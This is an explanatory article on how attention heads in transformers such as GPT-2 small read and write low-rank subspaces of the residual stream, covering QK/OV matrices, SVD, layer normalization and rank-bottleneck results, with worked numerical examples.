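# Low-rank subspaces in attention: how a head reads only a small slice of the residual stream

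## The residual stream, attention heads and the rank of a matrix

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It takes a text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes, at each position, a probability for every possible next token. The model keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for each token, and a stack of layers changes that vector step by step. Some of those layers contain attention heads, the only parts of the network that move information from one token to another. A head first multiplies the vector by matrices that map it to much shorter ones, and it can't use whatever those matrices discard in its later computation. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use as a standard test case, the vector has 768 numbers and each head works with 64. Researchers who study low-rank subspaces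 in attention want to know which 64 dimensions a head keeps, what they encode, and how heads in different layers come to use the same ones.

### The residual stream

GPT-2 small has 12 layers. Each contains 12 attention heads, followed by a feed-forward network (an MLP, or multilayer perceptron) that works on one token at a time. A token's vector starts as its embedding, the sum of a learned vector for the token and a learned vector for its position. Every head and every MLP then computes a vector of the same length, 768, and adds it on. At any depth, therefore,

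x = embedding + outputs of all earlier heads + outputs of all earlier MLPs.

After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns x into a score (a logit) for each token in the vocabulary. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running sum x the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. A vector that a head adds in layer 2 is still part of the sum in layer 9 unless a component in between adds its negative.

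A head "reads" from the stream by multiplying x by a matrix. This operation is linear, W(a + b) = Wa + Wb, so what the head reads is exactly the sum of one contribution from each earlier component. Layer normalization complicates this a little. Before each read, the model subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. Elhage and colleagues point out that every step except the division is a fixed map that can be folded into the matrix that follows. The division contributes a single scale factor per token and layer.

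*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, an undated note on a Columbia University computer science site, objects that people infer too much from the fact that the stream is a sum. If a vector v is added to the stream at one layer, the stream ten layers later is not the old one plus v, because every MLP and every normalization in between responds non-linearly and so changes its own term in the sum. The objection is right. The split into terms is exact for a run that has already happened, but it does not predict what an edit will do, so researchers rerun the model after each edit.

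In theory, the stream also has no preferred axes. If we take any rotation R of the 768-dimensional space and replace every reading matrix W by WR^T and every writing matrix W by RW, each head computes the same numbers as before, since R^T R is the identity. Such a rotation can spread a feature from coordinate 317 over all 768 coordinates without changing the model's predictions. *ARO* (2026) states that the invariance is exact if the model uses RMSNorm, a simpler normalization that only rescales, and if the same R applies everywhere from the embeddings to the output. Per-coordinate gains in the normalization break the symmetry unless one first folds them into the neighbouring weights.

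Although the algebra favours no particular basis for the residual stream, trained models do. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, studied a model with 200 million parameters and a 1,280-dimensional stream, and found that 20 to 60 coordinates took on extreme values in a typical layer. Rotating a version of the model with basis-independent normalization barely changed its test loss of about 3.02, and models trained with random rotations built in did as well as the ordinary one. So the network does not need its axes, but something in training favours them. They suspect Adam, the usual optimizer, which rescales updates one coordinate at a time, though they do not claim to have proved it. The freedom to rotate also shows up across training runs. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compares nine copies of the small model Pythia-70m, trained from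 different random seeds, and finds that their streams differ, to a first approximation, by a random rotation. A list of coordinates is therefore a poor description of what a head reads, and one has to look for directions instead.

### One head, step by step

This example follows one head at the last token, "to", of the unfinished sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". That token is i, and j runs over all the tokens up to and including i.

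1. The head multiplies the (normalized) residual vectors by three matrices, each of size d_head by d_model, here 64 by 768. This gives a query for the current token, q_i = W_Q x_i, and a key and a value for every token j, k_j = W_K x_j and v_j = W_V x_j. Each has 64 numbers.
2. It computes an attention score for each j: the dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of d_head, which is 8 in this model.
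3. The softmax turns scores into weights A_ij: take the exponential of each score and divide by the total, so that the weights are positive and sum to 1. If the query of "to" has a dot product of 24 with the key of "Mary" and 8 with the key of "John", the scores are 3 and 1, and "Mary" gets e² or about 7.4 times the weight of "John".
4. It forms the weighted sum of the values, r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j, still 64 numbers long.
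5. It multiplies by an output matrix W_O, of size 768 by 64, and adds W_O r_i to the residual stream at "to".

An attention head's queries and keys determine which positions it takes information from, and its values and output matrix determine what information it moves. These two computations depend on the weights only through the products W_Q^T W_K, called the QK matrix, and W_O W_V, called the OV matrix.

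Textbooks usually present the last step differently. They stack the result vectors of all 12 heads into one vector of 768 numbers and multiply it by a single 768-by-768 output matrix, which makes the heads look entangled. Elhage and colleagues showed in 2021 that this is only bookkeeping. Cut the big matrix into 12 blocks of 64 columns, one per head, and the product becomes

[W_O^1, W_O^2, …, W_O^12] · [r^1; r^2; …; r^12] = W_O^1 r^1 + W_O^2 r^2 + … + W_O^12 r^12.

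Each head has its own output matrix and adds its own vector to the residual stream. All the heads in a layer read the same stream and none receives another's output, so a head can influence only heads in later layers, and only through the vector it adds.

### Subspaces, rank and null space

A subspace is a set of vectors that contains all sums and scalar multiples of its members. In three dimensions, the interesting subspaces are the lines and planes through the origin.

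In a toy model with a three-dimensional stream and two-dimensional heads, a matrix with rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) sends the point (a, b, c) to (a, b). It keeps the first two coordinates and drops the third, the point's height, just as the sun directly overhead casts a point's shadow on the floor. The vertical axis is the null space of the matrix, the set of vectors that it sends to zero. Two points that differ only in height therefore produce the same output, and no later computation on that output can tell them apart.

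If neither row of a 2-by-3 matrix is a multiple of the other, the two rows span a plane, called the row space. Only the part of the input that lies in this plane affects the output. The null space, which contains the inputs that the matrix maps to zero, is the line perpendicular to the plane. If the second row is a multiple of the first, the row space is only a line, and the second output is always the same multiple of the first. Rank counts the independent directions in the output, so it drops from 2 to 1, and the null space grows from a line to a plane. The rank and the dimension of the null space always add up to the number of input dimensions, so a 64-by-768 matrix has rank at most 64 and a null space of at least 704 dimensions.

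A caution about the word "projection". In geometry it means the shadow proper, the nearest point in the subspace, with all lengths inside the subspace left alone. People who work on transformers also call W_Q, W_K and W_V projection matrices, and these stretch some directions of the subspace far more than others. A matrix that multiplies one direction by 3 and another by 0.01 has rank 2, yet for most purposes it reads one dimension. (Effective rank is the name for measures that take this into account.)

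### SVD and PCA

Singular value decomposition, or SVD, makes the stretching explicit. It writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces,

W = σ_1 u_1 v_1^T + σ_2 u_2 v_2^T + …,

in which the v's are perpendicular unit vectors in the input space, the u's are perpendicular unit vectors in the output space, and the singular values σ are positive numbers in falling order. Applied to a vector x, each piece measures how much of x lies along its v, multiplies by its σ, and puts out that much of its u. The number of non-zero singular values is the rank, as *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) notes. For a query matrix the v's are directions in the residual stream, in order of how strongly the head's queries respond to them, and if one keeps only the first few pieces one gets the best approximation to W of that rank.

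Principal component analysis (PCA) takes a cloud of data points, such as a head's queries on ten thousand tokens, and finds the direction along which the cloud varies most. It then finds the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance, and so on. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, describe the coordinates along these directions as new uncorrelated variables that successively maximize variance. If the first three directions hold nearly all of the variance, the cloud is nearly three-dimensional, and three numbers per point describe it well.

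PCA is the SVD applied to centred data. We subtract the mean from the data, put the centred vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix X, and take its SVD. The left singular vectors (the u's) are the principal directions, as *Unsupervised and Supervised Principal Component Analysis* (2019) shows, and the variance along each is σ² divided by one less than the number of points. Without centring, the first direction may mostly point towards the mean. In practice, PCA differs from the SVD of a weight matrix in where the matrix comes from. The SVD of a weight matrix requires no text and describes what a head would respond to if it were present in the input. PCA describes the data from a particular sample of text, so its results can change with the sample.

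### Why dimensions are scarce

In any model that makes full use of its components, they have to share dimensions of the residual stream, which makes the channel between two heads harder to find than if each component had its own part. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, and each can write to as many as 64 dimensions. The 12 heads in a single layer could fill all 768 dimensions of the stream without overlap, so the other 132 heads and all the MLPs would have to share space with them. Elhage and colleagues made this argument in 2021 with MLP neurons. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so at layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the layers below contain 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Those neurons all communicate through the stream with just as many neurons in the layers above.

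They concluded that the components communicate in superposition, meaning the model stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. A flat sheet has room for only two perpendicular directions, but it can hold three at 120 degrees to one another. Those three interfere, so a read along one also picks up minus one half of whatever lies along each of the others. A space with hundreds of dimensions has room for a great many almost perpendicular directions, and the interference stays tolerable as long as few of the overlapping features are active at once.

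This count includes every component that could write to the stream, though fewer may do so on any given text. Elhage and colleagues found with PCA that token embeddings and unembeddings in large models take up a fairly small fraction of the dimensions, leaving the rest free. But they also saw hints that some heads and neurons erase what earlier ones wrote, as one would expect if space were short. A later experiment also suggests that space is short. In *Residual Matrix Transformers*, Mak and Flanigan (2025) replaced the stream with a memory matrix whose size they could increase without adding compute or parameters, and a larger memory improved performance. Their model reached the loss of an ordinary transformer with 58% less computation. They also changed how layers store and retrieve information, so this saving cannot be attributed to the extra space alone.

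### The indirect-object task

Much of the evidence on what heads pass to one another comes from the sentence about Mary and John. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, built a large set of such sentences from 15 templates and a list of 100 first names. The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, because "John" has already appeared as the one who gives. Over 100,000 examples GPT-2 small gave the indirect object a higher score than the subject 99.3% of the time. (*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model. The gap is probably a matter of scoring: it is easier to rank "Mary" above "John" than to rank it above every other token.)

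To find the heads responsible, Wang and colleagues ran the model on each sentence and on a copy with three unrelated names. They then replaced a head's output on the original sentence with its output on the copy, but only along the direct routes to one chosen destination, and measured how far the preference for "Mary" fell. They found a circuit of 26 heads, in which three groups are central. In the usual notation, 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, with both numbers counted from zero.

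| Head type | Heads in GPT-2 small | Acts at | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 3.0 | the second "John" | Attends to the first "John" and writes a signal that the name is a repeat, and where it first stood |
| Inhibition ("S-inhibition") | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | the final "to" | Attends to the second "John" and shifts the name movers' queries away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | the final "to" | Attends to the remaining name, "Mary", and copies it to the output |

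Wang and colleagues also split the inhibition heads' signal into two parts, one identifying the repeated name and the other identifying the position where that name first appeared. They fed the model inhibition outputs from sentences in which one or both parts were scrambled or reversed. The difference between the two names' logits was about 2.31 times the position signal plus 0.99 times the name signal, where each signal counts as 1 when intact and −1 when reversed. Position has more than twice the effect, so most of the signal means "avoid the first name" or "avoid the second name", regardless of what the names are.

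A message with so few possible values should not need many dimensions, and researchers already know which heads send and receive it. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) chose these heads in *Talking Heads* for that reason. They knew that head 3.0 feeds the values of head 7.9 and that head 7.9 feeds the queries of head 9.9, so a method meant to find channels between heads in the weights should find these two channels.

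## How the projection matrices fix what a head can read and write

A channel from head 7.9 to the queries of head 9.9 can only use directions that head 7.9 can write and the query matrix of head 9.9 can read. The weights alone determine both sets of directions, so we can find them without running the model.

### Read and write subspaces

Let x be the vector that a head multiplies by its matrices (the residual vector after layer normalization), and let n be any vector in the null space of W_Q, so that W_Q n = 0. Then

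W_Q(x + n) = W_Q x + W_Q n = W_Q x.

The query stays the same, and so does every attention score that the head computes from it, however large n is.

Only the part of x in the row space of W_Q, which is perpendicular to the null space, affects the query, so the row space is the head's read subspace for queries. Adding any nonzero vector from this subspace to x changes the query, because a vector in the row space that W_Q mapped to zero would have to be perpendicular to itself, and only the zero vector is. Similarly, the read subspace for keys is the row space of W_K, and the read subspace for values is the row space of W_V. GPT-2 also adds a learned constant (a bias) to each query, key and value, but it is the same for every token and doesn't change these subspaces.

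On the output side, the head adds W_O r_i to the stream. This product is a weighted sum of W_O's columns. In GPT-2 small, W_O has 64 columns, so the head always adds a combination of the same 64 vectors, whatever the text or attention weights. The span of those vectors is the head's write subspace. Elhage and colleagues point out that because these subspaces are so small, two heads can easily write to completely separate ones and not interact.

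### The QK and OV matrices

If we substitute the definitions of query and key into the dot product, we get

q_i · k_j = (W_Q x_i)^T (W_K x_j) = x_i^T (W_Q^T W_K) x_j,

and if we substitute the definition of the value into the head's output, we get

W_O r_i = Σ_j A_ij (W_O W_V) x_j.

The QK matrix W_Q^T W_K and the OV matrix W_O W_V are both d_model by d_model, but neither can use the whole residual stream. Applying the QK matrix to x_j means computing W_K x_j, which has d_head numbers, and then applying W_Q^T. A linear map from a space of d_head dimensions has at most d_head independent outputs, so the product has rank at most d_head. The same bound holds for the OV matrix, which first maps x_j to W_V x_j, also d_head numbers. In GPT-2 small, each product has 589,824 entries but a rank of at most 64, out of a possible 768.

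If W_Q and W_K both have full rank, the QK matrix has rank d_head, and its null spaces on the two sides are those of W_Q and W_K. One can then recover both read subspaces from the QK matrix without knowing its two factors. The matrix is also generally not symmetric, and the directions that matter in the destination token, which supplies the query, generally differ from those that matter in the source token, which supplies the key.

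The products W_Q^T W_K and W_O W_V are useful for thinking about the model but impractical for running it, since multiplying by a 768-by-768 matrix takes far more computation than multiplying by two thin ones. In *Patterns and Messages*, McCormick (2025) suggests calling W_Q^T W_K x_j the pattern of token j and W_O W_V x_j its message. The pattern is as long as the residual stream vector, and each destination token compares it with its own residual stream vector. The destination then receives the message in proportion to the match. In this view, queries, keys and values are intermediate results.

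### A head small enough to do by hand

Take a stream with four dimensions and a head with one, so that W_Q and W_K are single rows and the division by √d_head does nothing:

W_Q = (1, 0, 1, 0), W_K = (0, 1, 0, −1).

We ignore layer normalization for now. In this example, the destination token has the vector (2, 5, 1, −3) and the source token has (7, 4, 0, 1). The query is 2 + 1 = 3, the key is 4 − 1 = 3, and the score is 9. If the destination vector is instead (0, 8, 3, 6), all four coordinates change, but the query is 0 + 3 = 3 and the score is still 9. This is because W_Q maps the difference between the two destination vectors, (−2, 3, 2, 9), to −2 + 2 = 0. Both destination vectors have the same projection, (1.5, 0, 1.5, 0), onto the read subspace, which is the line through (1, 0, 1, 0).

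The QK matrix for this head is

| | source 1 | source 2 | source 3 | source 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **destination 1** | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **destination 2** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **destination 3** | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **destination 4** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every row is a multiple of (0, 1, 0, −1), so the rank is 1. The two zero rows correspond to destination coordinates that have no effect, and the two zero columns to source coordinates that have none.

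The replacement doesn't change the destination's query, but it does change its key, from 5 + 3 = 8 to 8 − 6 = 2. A token in GPT-2 can attend to itself, so the destination's score with itself falls from 24 to 6. If the source and destination are the only two tokens, the attention weight on the source rises from almost nothing to about 95%, although the source's score stays at 9. A change leaves the whole head unaffected only if it lies in the null spaces of W_Q, W_K and W_V at once.

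For the output, let W_V = (1, 0, 0, 0) and let W_O be the single column (0, 0, 1, 1). The source token's value is 7, so with an attention weight of 0.5 it contributes 0.5 × 7 × (0, 0, 1, 1) = (0, 0, 3.5, 3.5). Every other token also contributes a multiple of (0, 0, 1, 1), so the head can only write multiples of that vector, whatever the input.

### Counting the dimensions

Each head in GPT-2 small has 64 dimensions, a twelfth of the residual stream's 768. In Llama 3.1 8B, each head has 128, or one thirty-second of the stream's 4,096.

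The fraction tends to fall as models grow. In *On the Benefits of Rank in Attention Layers*, Amsel, Yehudai and Bruna (2024) compared the settings of well-known transformers and found that most use between 64 and 128 dimensions per head, although the width of the stream varies widely. Nearly all of them set the number of heads to d_model divided by d_head, a convention that standard software libraries build in. Amsel and colleagues know of no theoretical or experimental reason to prefer it. The widths here come from their comparison, except in the row for Llama 3.1 8B.

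| Model | d_model | d_head | Share of the stream that one matrix can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original transformer (2017) | 512 | 64 | 12.5% |
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 64 | 8.3% |
| BERT-Large | 1,024 | 64 | 6.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 128 | 3.1% |
| LaMDA | 8,192 | 128 | 1.6% |
| Gopher 280B | 16,384 | 128 | 0.8% |

These shares are for a single matrix. W_Q, W_K and W_V can have different row spaces, and if the three don't overlap, together they span 3 × d_head dimensions. A head in GPT-2 small can therefore respond to up to 192 dimensions, a quarter of the stream, but at most 64 of them affect its queries, 64 its keys and 64 its values. The phrase "the subspace of a head" is ambiguous unless it specifies which matrix is meant.

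These limits on single heads don't have to limit a whole layer. The 12 heads in a layer of GPT-2 small can together read from and write to the entire residual stream. If the 768 rows of their 12 query matrices are linearly independent, every direction in the stream affects at least one head's query, and the same goes for keys and values.

### Heads that share keys and values

In Llama 3.1 8B, as in many recent models, each head has its own W_Q, but several heads share one W_K and one W_V. This design, called grouped-query attention, saves memory during text generation, when the model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a cache that becomes very large for long texts. Multi-query attention is the extreme case, in which all heads in a layer share a single W_K and W_V.

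Llama 3.1 8B has 32 query matrices per layer but only 8 key matrices and 8 value matrices, each shared by four heads. Together, a layer's queries can cover all 32 × 128 = 4,096 dimensions of the residual stream. Its keys can cover at most 8 × 128 = 1,024, so at least three quarters of the stream's dimensions have no influence on any key in that layer, and the same is true of values. Changing a key matrix changes the keys for all four heads that share it. Each head has its own output matrix, so heads that share values can still write them to different subspaces of the stream.

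O'Neill, Clancy and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Key Value Attention*, measured how much variety heads lose by sharing keys. They trained models with 2.5 billion parameters and 18 heads per layer, and used the similarity between the heads' QK matrices to calculate an effective number of different heads, as a percentage of the maximum. Ordinary attention scored 98.9%, grouped-query attention with three heads to a group 95.4%, and multi-query attention 86.2%. When they subtracted the average QK matrix to compare only what differs between heads, multi-query attention rose to 91.0% and ordinary attention fell to 94.0%. They interpret the rise as heads compensating for shared keys by making their queries more different.

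It's less clear how much this hurts performance. In the 2.5-billion-parameter models, the test loss was 2.389 for ordinary attention, 2.397 for grouped and 2.408 for multi-query. With 6.3 billion parameters, the multi-query model had a lower loss than the ordinary one (2.304 against 2.319), but it solved only 4.3% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, compared with 14.6% for the ordinary model. O'Neill and colleagues propose an alternative, low-rank key-value attention, which gives each head the shared key and value matrices plus its own low-rank correction to each. It had a lower loss than ordinary attention at all four sizes they tried, with about half the cache. In their models, a correction with a rank of around 0.4 times d_head was enough, so the heads' key and value matrices apparently had to differ somewhat but didn't have to be fully independent.

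### Re-mixing the dimensions inside a head

What a head reads depends on both the row space of W_Q and how much the matrix stretches each direction in it. The effect of each coordinate of the stream on the attention score also depends on the keys. If a head has two dimensions and W_Q has the rows (10, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0.1, 0, 0), the matrix scales the first coordinate a hundred times more than the second. But if the head's keys are a hundred times larger along the second dimension, both coordinates affect the score equally.

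In fact one can shift this weighting between queries and keys at will. Take any invertible matrix M of size d_head by d_head and replace

W_Q by M W_Q, and W_K by M^−T W_K,

where M^−T is the inverse of M's transpose. The new dot product is

(M q)^T (M^−T k) = q^T M^T M^−T k = q^T k,

so every score and every attention weight stays as it was. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) states this as a lemma, and *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) extends it to models with biases, which one transforms in the same way. For values and outputs, one replaces W_V by N W_V and W_O by W_O N^−1, and the OV matrix does not change.

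The read subspaces do not change either. Since M is invertible, M W_Q x is zero exactly when W_Q x is zero, so the null space and row space stay the same. The queries and keys do change, both in length and in how they vary. Suppose that, over some sample of text, the two coordinates of a head's queries are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, and the same is true of its keys. Let M multiply the first query coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1. The first coordinate now holds 99.99% of the queries' variance. The keys undergo the opposite change, so their second coordinate now holds 99.99% of their variance. Applying PCA to the queries alone would give one dimension, and applying it to the keys alone would give a different one. The head still computes q_1 k_1 + q_2 k_2, with two equally important terms.

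M can be chosen so that the rows of W_Q are perpendicular and of equal length. W_Q then weights all the directions it reads equally, and any unequal weighting is in W_K. How the weighting is split between the two matrices is arbitrary, because what the head computes depends only on their product. In GPT-2 small, M contains 64² = 4,096 free numbers per head, which have no effect on any score.

Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, shows that this can mislead people in practice. Researchers sometimes rank heads by the size of the gradient (how strongly the training loss responds to small changes in a head's weights) and then delete the lowest-ranked heads. Multiplying W_Q by a number c and dividing W_K by c doesn't change the function the model computes, but it divides the gradient of W_Q by c and multiplies that of W_K by c. Kim rescaled the heads of trained models this way,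 checked that the predictions were the same, and ranked the heads again. Over 66 tests on text classifiers, the old and new lists of the top three heads typically had only one head in common. In the largest pruning test, on a model that classifies the sentiment of film reviews, Kim deleted 22 heads under each ranking, 18 of them the same. One pruned model was right 94.84% of the time and the other 50.92%, about chance.

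Kim chose those rescalings, and training may not produce such lopsided weights. In eight public models, Kim needed factors of only 0.837 to 1.077 to bring the paired matrices into balance. But testing one factor per pair of matrices is a far coarser check than testing all possible M, and individual dimensions can still be imbalanced when the overall sizes are balanced, as in the example with 10 and 0.1. Kim suggests either balancing the factors before measuring anything or using quantities that depend only on the product. O'Neill and colleagues used the product when they compared heads by their QK matrices.

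Newer architectures leave less freedom in choosing M and N. Under grouped-query attention, a change to the shared keys forces the same M on every query matrix in the group. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) proves that, if the matrices have full rank and no two heads have the same QK matrix, the only freedom is the choice of one M and one N per group. Rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position, restricts M further. According to *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026), M then has only d_head free parameters instead of d_head², or 128 instead of 16,384 for Llama 3.1 8B. The choice of N is unaffected because the model doesn't rotate its values.

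### What layer normalization changes

So far x has been the vector after normalization. Other components write to the stream before normalization, so to find out whether a head can read what they write, one has to include this step. *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (2023) describes its first two steps geometrically: subtracting the mean projects the vector onto the hyperplane perpendicular to (1, 1, …, 1), and dividing by the standard deviation then gives it the length √d_model. Let P be the projection, G the diagonal matrix of learned gains, b the learned bias and σ the standard deviation. The query is then

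q = (1/σ) W_Q G P x + W_Q b.

The head's read subspace on the raw stream is therefore the row space of W_Q G P rather than that of W_Q. It still has at most d_head dimensions, but it may differ from the row space of W_Q, and it never includes the all-ones direction.

In the four-dimensional example, with gains of 1 and no bias, W_Q P = (½, −½, ½, −½). The destinations (2, 5, 1, −3) and (0, 8, 3, 6), which the head could not tell apart, now give 0.5 and −5.5 before the division. They differ because the second vector has a much higher mean, and the head now reads each coordinate relative to its vector's mean. In a 768-dimensional model, the projection still removes only one direction, so it should matter much less. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) argues that removing this direction is redundant once a model is trained, and that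 RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and is used in Llama models, is preferable.

That leaves the division by σ, which depends on x. With RMSNorm, the example's two destinations again have the same unnormalized query of 3, but the model divides it by 3.12 for the first and by 5.22 for the second, whose vector is longer. If we normalize the source as well, the scores are 0.71 and 0.42. A change in the null space of the folded matrix can thus still change the query's length, but in a model without biases it can't change the query's direction.

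The effect of the factor 1/σ on attention depends on which token has changed. At the destination, the factor multiplies all the scores, so attention becomes sharper or flatter but the ranking of the sources stays the same. At a source, it multiplies only that token's score, which can move it up or down relative to the others, and it also scales the value that the token passes on. Some models, such as those of O'Neill and colleagues, normalize queries and keys again after the projection. This cancels the factor 1/σ, so if such a model has no biases, its queries and keys don't depend on anything in the null space of the folded matrix.

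### The cost of narrow heads

A head that compares tokens in only a few dimensions can't produce every pattern of attention. Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues (2020) proved a theorem about this in *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models*, for a single head as wide as the stream (d_head = d_model = d). Let n be the number of tokens, and let P now be a table of positive attention weights that sum to 1 for each destination.

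- If d ≥ n and the n token vectors are linearly independent, then for every such P there are matrices W_Q and W_K that produce exactly these weights.
- If d < n, there are token vectors and a table P that no choice of W_Q and W_K can produce.

The proof of the positive half uses the fact that independent token vectors, as columns of a matrix X, have a left inverse, a matrix X† with X†X equal to the identity. Building X† into W_Q and W_K cancels the token vectors, so the table of dot products can take any values. Setting it to √d · log P makes the softmax return P. The proof of the negative half uses the smallest possible example, with d = 1 and two tokens whose vectors are 1 and 0. The second token's query is zero, so both its scores are zero and it must divide its attention equally, which rules out weights of 0.75 and 0.25.

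The theorem lets the matrices be chosen after seeing the sentence, whereas a real model must use the same matrices for every sentence. It also concerns heads as wide as the stream, and Bhojanapalli and colleagues extend its conclusion to narrow heads with d_head < n without a separate proof. A short argument covers that case. The logarithm of an attention weight is the score minus a constant that depends only on the destination. The table of scores has rank at most d_head, and subtracting one constant per destination adds at most 1, so if P is the table of attention weights, log P has rank at most d_head + 1. In GPT-2 small that is 65. The model can process 1,024 tokens, and the attention weights from the last 512 to the first 512 form a table whose logarithm could have rank 512. A single head therefore cannot produce most conceivable patterns of that size, whatever its learned weights.

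"Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models" tested the idea on BERT-Large, a language model with 1,024 dimensions that spent most of its training on sequences of 128 tokens. By convention, adding heads makes each one narrower. Going from 8 heads of 128 dimensions to 32 heads of 32 dimensions lowered the score on SQuAD, a question-answering benchmark, from 90.89 to 90.45, and accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence implies another, from 85.0% to 84.4%. The drop is small, but it begins at d_head < 128, which is consistent with the theorem. With the head size instead fixed at 128 in a model with 512 dimensions, going from 8 to 32 heads raised the SQuAD score from 89.6 to 90.95. That model also grew from 168 to 319 million parameters, so the gain can't be attributed to the extra heads alone. Still, it scored slightly higher than the standard BERT-Large with 16 heads (90.61),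 which has 336 million parameters and a residual stream twice as wide.

Bhojanapalli and colleagues recommended making d_head as large as the number of tokens, n. Model builders have not done so. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, accepts about 128,000 tokens but has 128 dimensions per head. Small heads may work partly because useful attention patterns are much simpler than arbitrary ones. Amsel and colleagues cite a result by Likhosherstov, Choromanski and Weller that a rank of about log n is enough for any sparse pattern, in which each token attends to only a few others.

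Amsel and colleagues show that for some tasks, several narrow heads in a layer cannot do together what none can do alone. In their task, the model receives a set of points on the unit sphere in d dimensions and has to return the one nearest to a given point y on the sphere. A single head with d_head = d does this easily. The squared distance from a point x to y is 2 − 2 x·y, so the nearest point is the one with the largest dot product with y. If the QK matrix is the identity times a large number, nearly all the attention goes to that point, and if the OV matrix is the identity, the head copies it.

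A head of rank r reads the candidate points along only r directions. The task treats all directions alike, so the information about which point is nearest is spread evenly over all d, and each head reads only a small part of it. Amsel and colleagues prove that to reach a relative error of ε, a single layer needs on the order of (d/r)^(1/ε) heads, even with two candidate points. For very high accuracy, the number of heads grows exponentially with d − r. This holds even if each head can use any function to turn what it reads into attention weights and has a full-rank OV matrix. For a variant of the task in which each point has a fixed handicap, even heads with 99% of the full width fail in high dimensions, unless their number or the size of their output weights grows exponentially.

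They also trained ordinary transformers, with MLPs and normalization, on a version of the task in which the model must find the farthest point from each of 16 points in 64 dimensions. In a one-layer model, heads of the full 64 dimensions learned the task, with a QK matrix very close to a large negative multiple of the identity. A layer with 128 heads of 32 dimensions failed, though it had far more parameters than a single full-width head. The conference version of the paper, *Quality over Quantity in Attention Layers*, gives the practical warning in its subtitle. Under the usual convention, adding heads makes each one narrower, which can severely reduce accuracy on such tasks.

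Depth helps to some extent. A rank-1 head with random weights that has to choose between two points is right slightly more than half the time, by a margin of about 1/√d. A second layer can tally the votes of many such heads. Amsel and colleagues prove that about d³/ε² heads are enough, provided that the input has a few extra dimensions to hold the tally. In their experiments, narrow heads did better with several layers than with one, but they remained well behind full-width heads and got worse as the number of points grew. Amsel and colleagues conjecture that no fixed-size transformer with narrow heads can solve the task for every number of points.

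How far this applies to language models depends on what their heads have to compare. The proofs assume points spread evenly over the sphere, with no direction more important than another, and Amsel and colleagues list the extension to text as an open problem. They also cite work by Mahdavi, Liao and Thrampoulidis on memorization, a task that favours the usual convention. The number of examples an attention layer can memorize depends on d_head times the number of heads, so many narrow heads do as well as a few wide ones. The name movers in GPT-2 small have a much easier job than finding a nearest neighbour, because they mainly need information about whether to avoid the first name or the second.

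## Singular directions of a head's weight matrices

An SVD of W_Q alone can give any ranking of the directions that a head reads, depending on how the dimensions inside the head are mixed. The QK matrix doesn't depend on that mixing, so it is the better matrix to decompose.

### The attention score as a sum of pairs

The QK matrix has rank at most d_head, so its SVD has at most d_head terms, or 64 in GPT-2 small:

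W_Q^T W_K = σ_1 u_1 v_1^T + σ_2 u_2 v_2^T + … + σ_64 u_64 v_64^T.

Let s_ij be the dot product of the query of destination i and the key of source j, before the division by √d_head. Then

s_ij = Σ_k σ_k (u_k · x_i)(v_k · x_j).

Each term is the product of the amount of u_k in the destination, the amount of v_k in the source, and the strength σ_k. It raises the score if the two amounts have the same sign and lowers it if they have opposite signs. Flipping the signs of both u_k and v_k leaves the term unchanged, so the sign of the amount along u_k has no meaning by itself.

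The four-dimensional head from the previous section had W_Q = (1, 0, 1, 0) and W_K = (0, 1, 0, −1). Its QK matrix has a single pair of singular directions, u = (1, 0, 1, 0)/√2 and v = (0, 1, 0, −1)/√2, with strength 2. The destination (2, 5, 1, −3) has a component of 3/√2 along u, and the source (7, 4, 0, 1) has a component of 3/√2 along v, so the score is 2 × 3/√2 × 3/√2 = 9, as before.

The dot product is a sum of 64 products, one per dimension of the head, and every re-mixing of those dimensions gives 64 other products with the same total. The SVD gives the version in which the u's are perpendicular to one another and so are the v's. If all the singular values differ, there is only one such version, apart from the signs.

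One can compute the SVD of the 768-by-768 QK matrix by taking the SVD of a 64-by-64 matrix instead. The standard QR decomposition factors W_Q^T into B_1 C_1 and W_K^T into B_2 C_2, where the columns of B_1 and of B_2 are perpendicular unit vectors and C_1 and C_2 are 64 by 64. The QK matrix is then B_1 (C_1 C_2^T) B_2^T. The SVD of C_1 C_2^T gives the strengths, and multiplying its left singular vectors by B_1 and its right singular vectors by B_2 gives the directions in the residual stream.

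For the OV matrix, the same decomposition gives

W_O W_V x_j = Σ_k σ_k (v_k · x_j) u_k.

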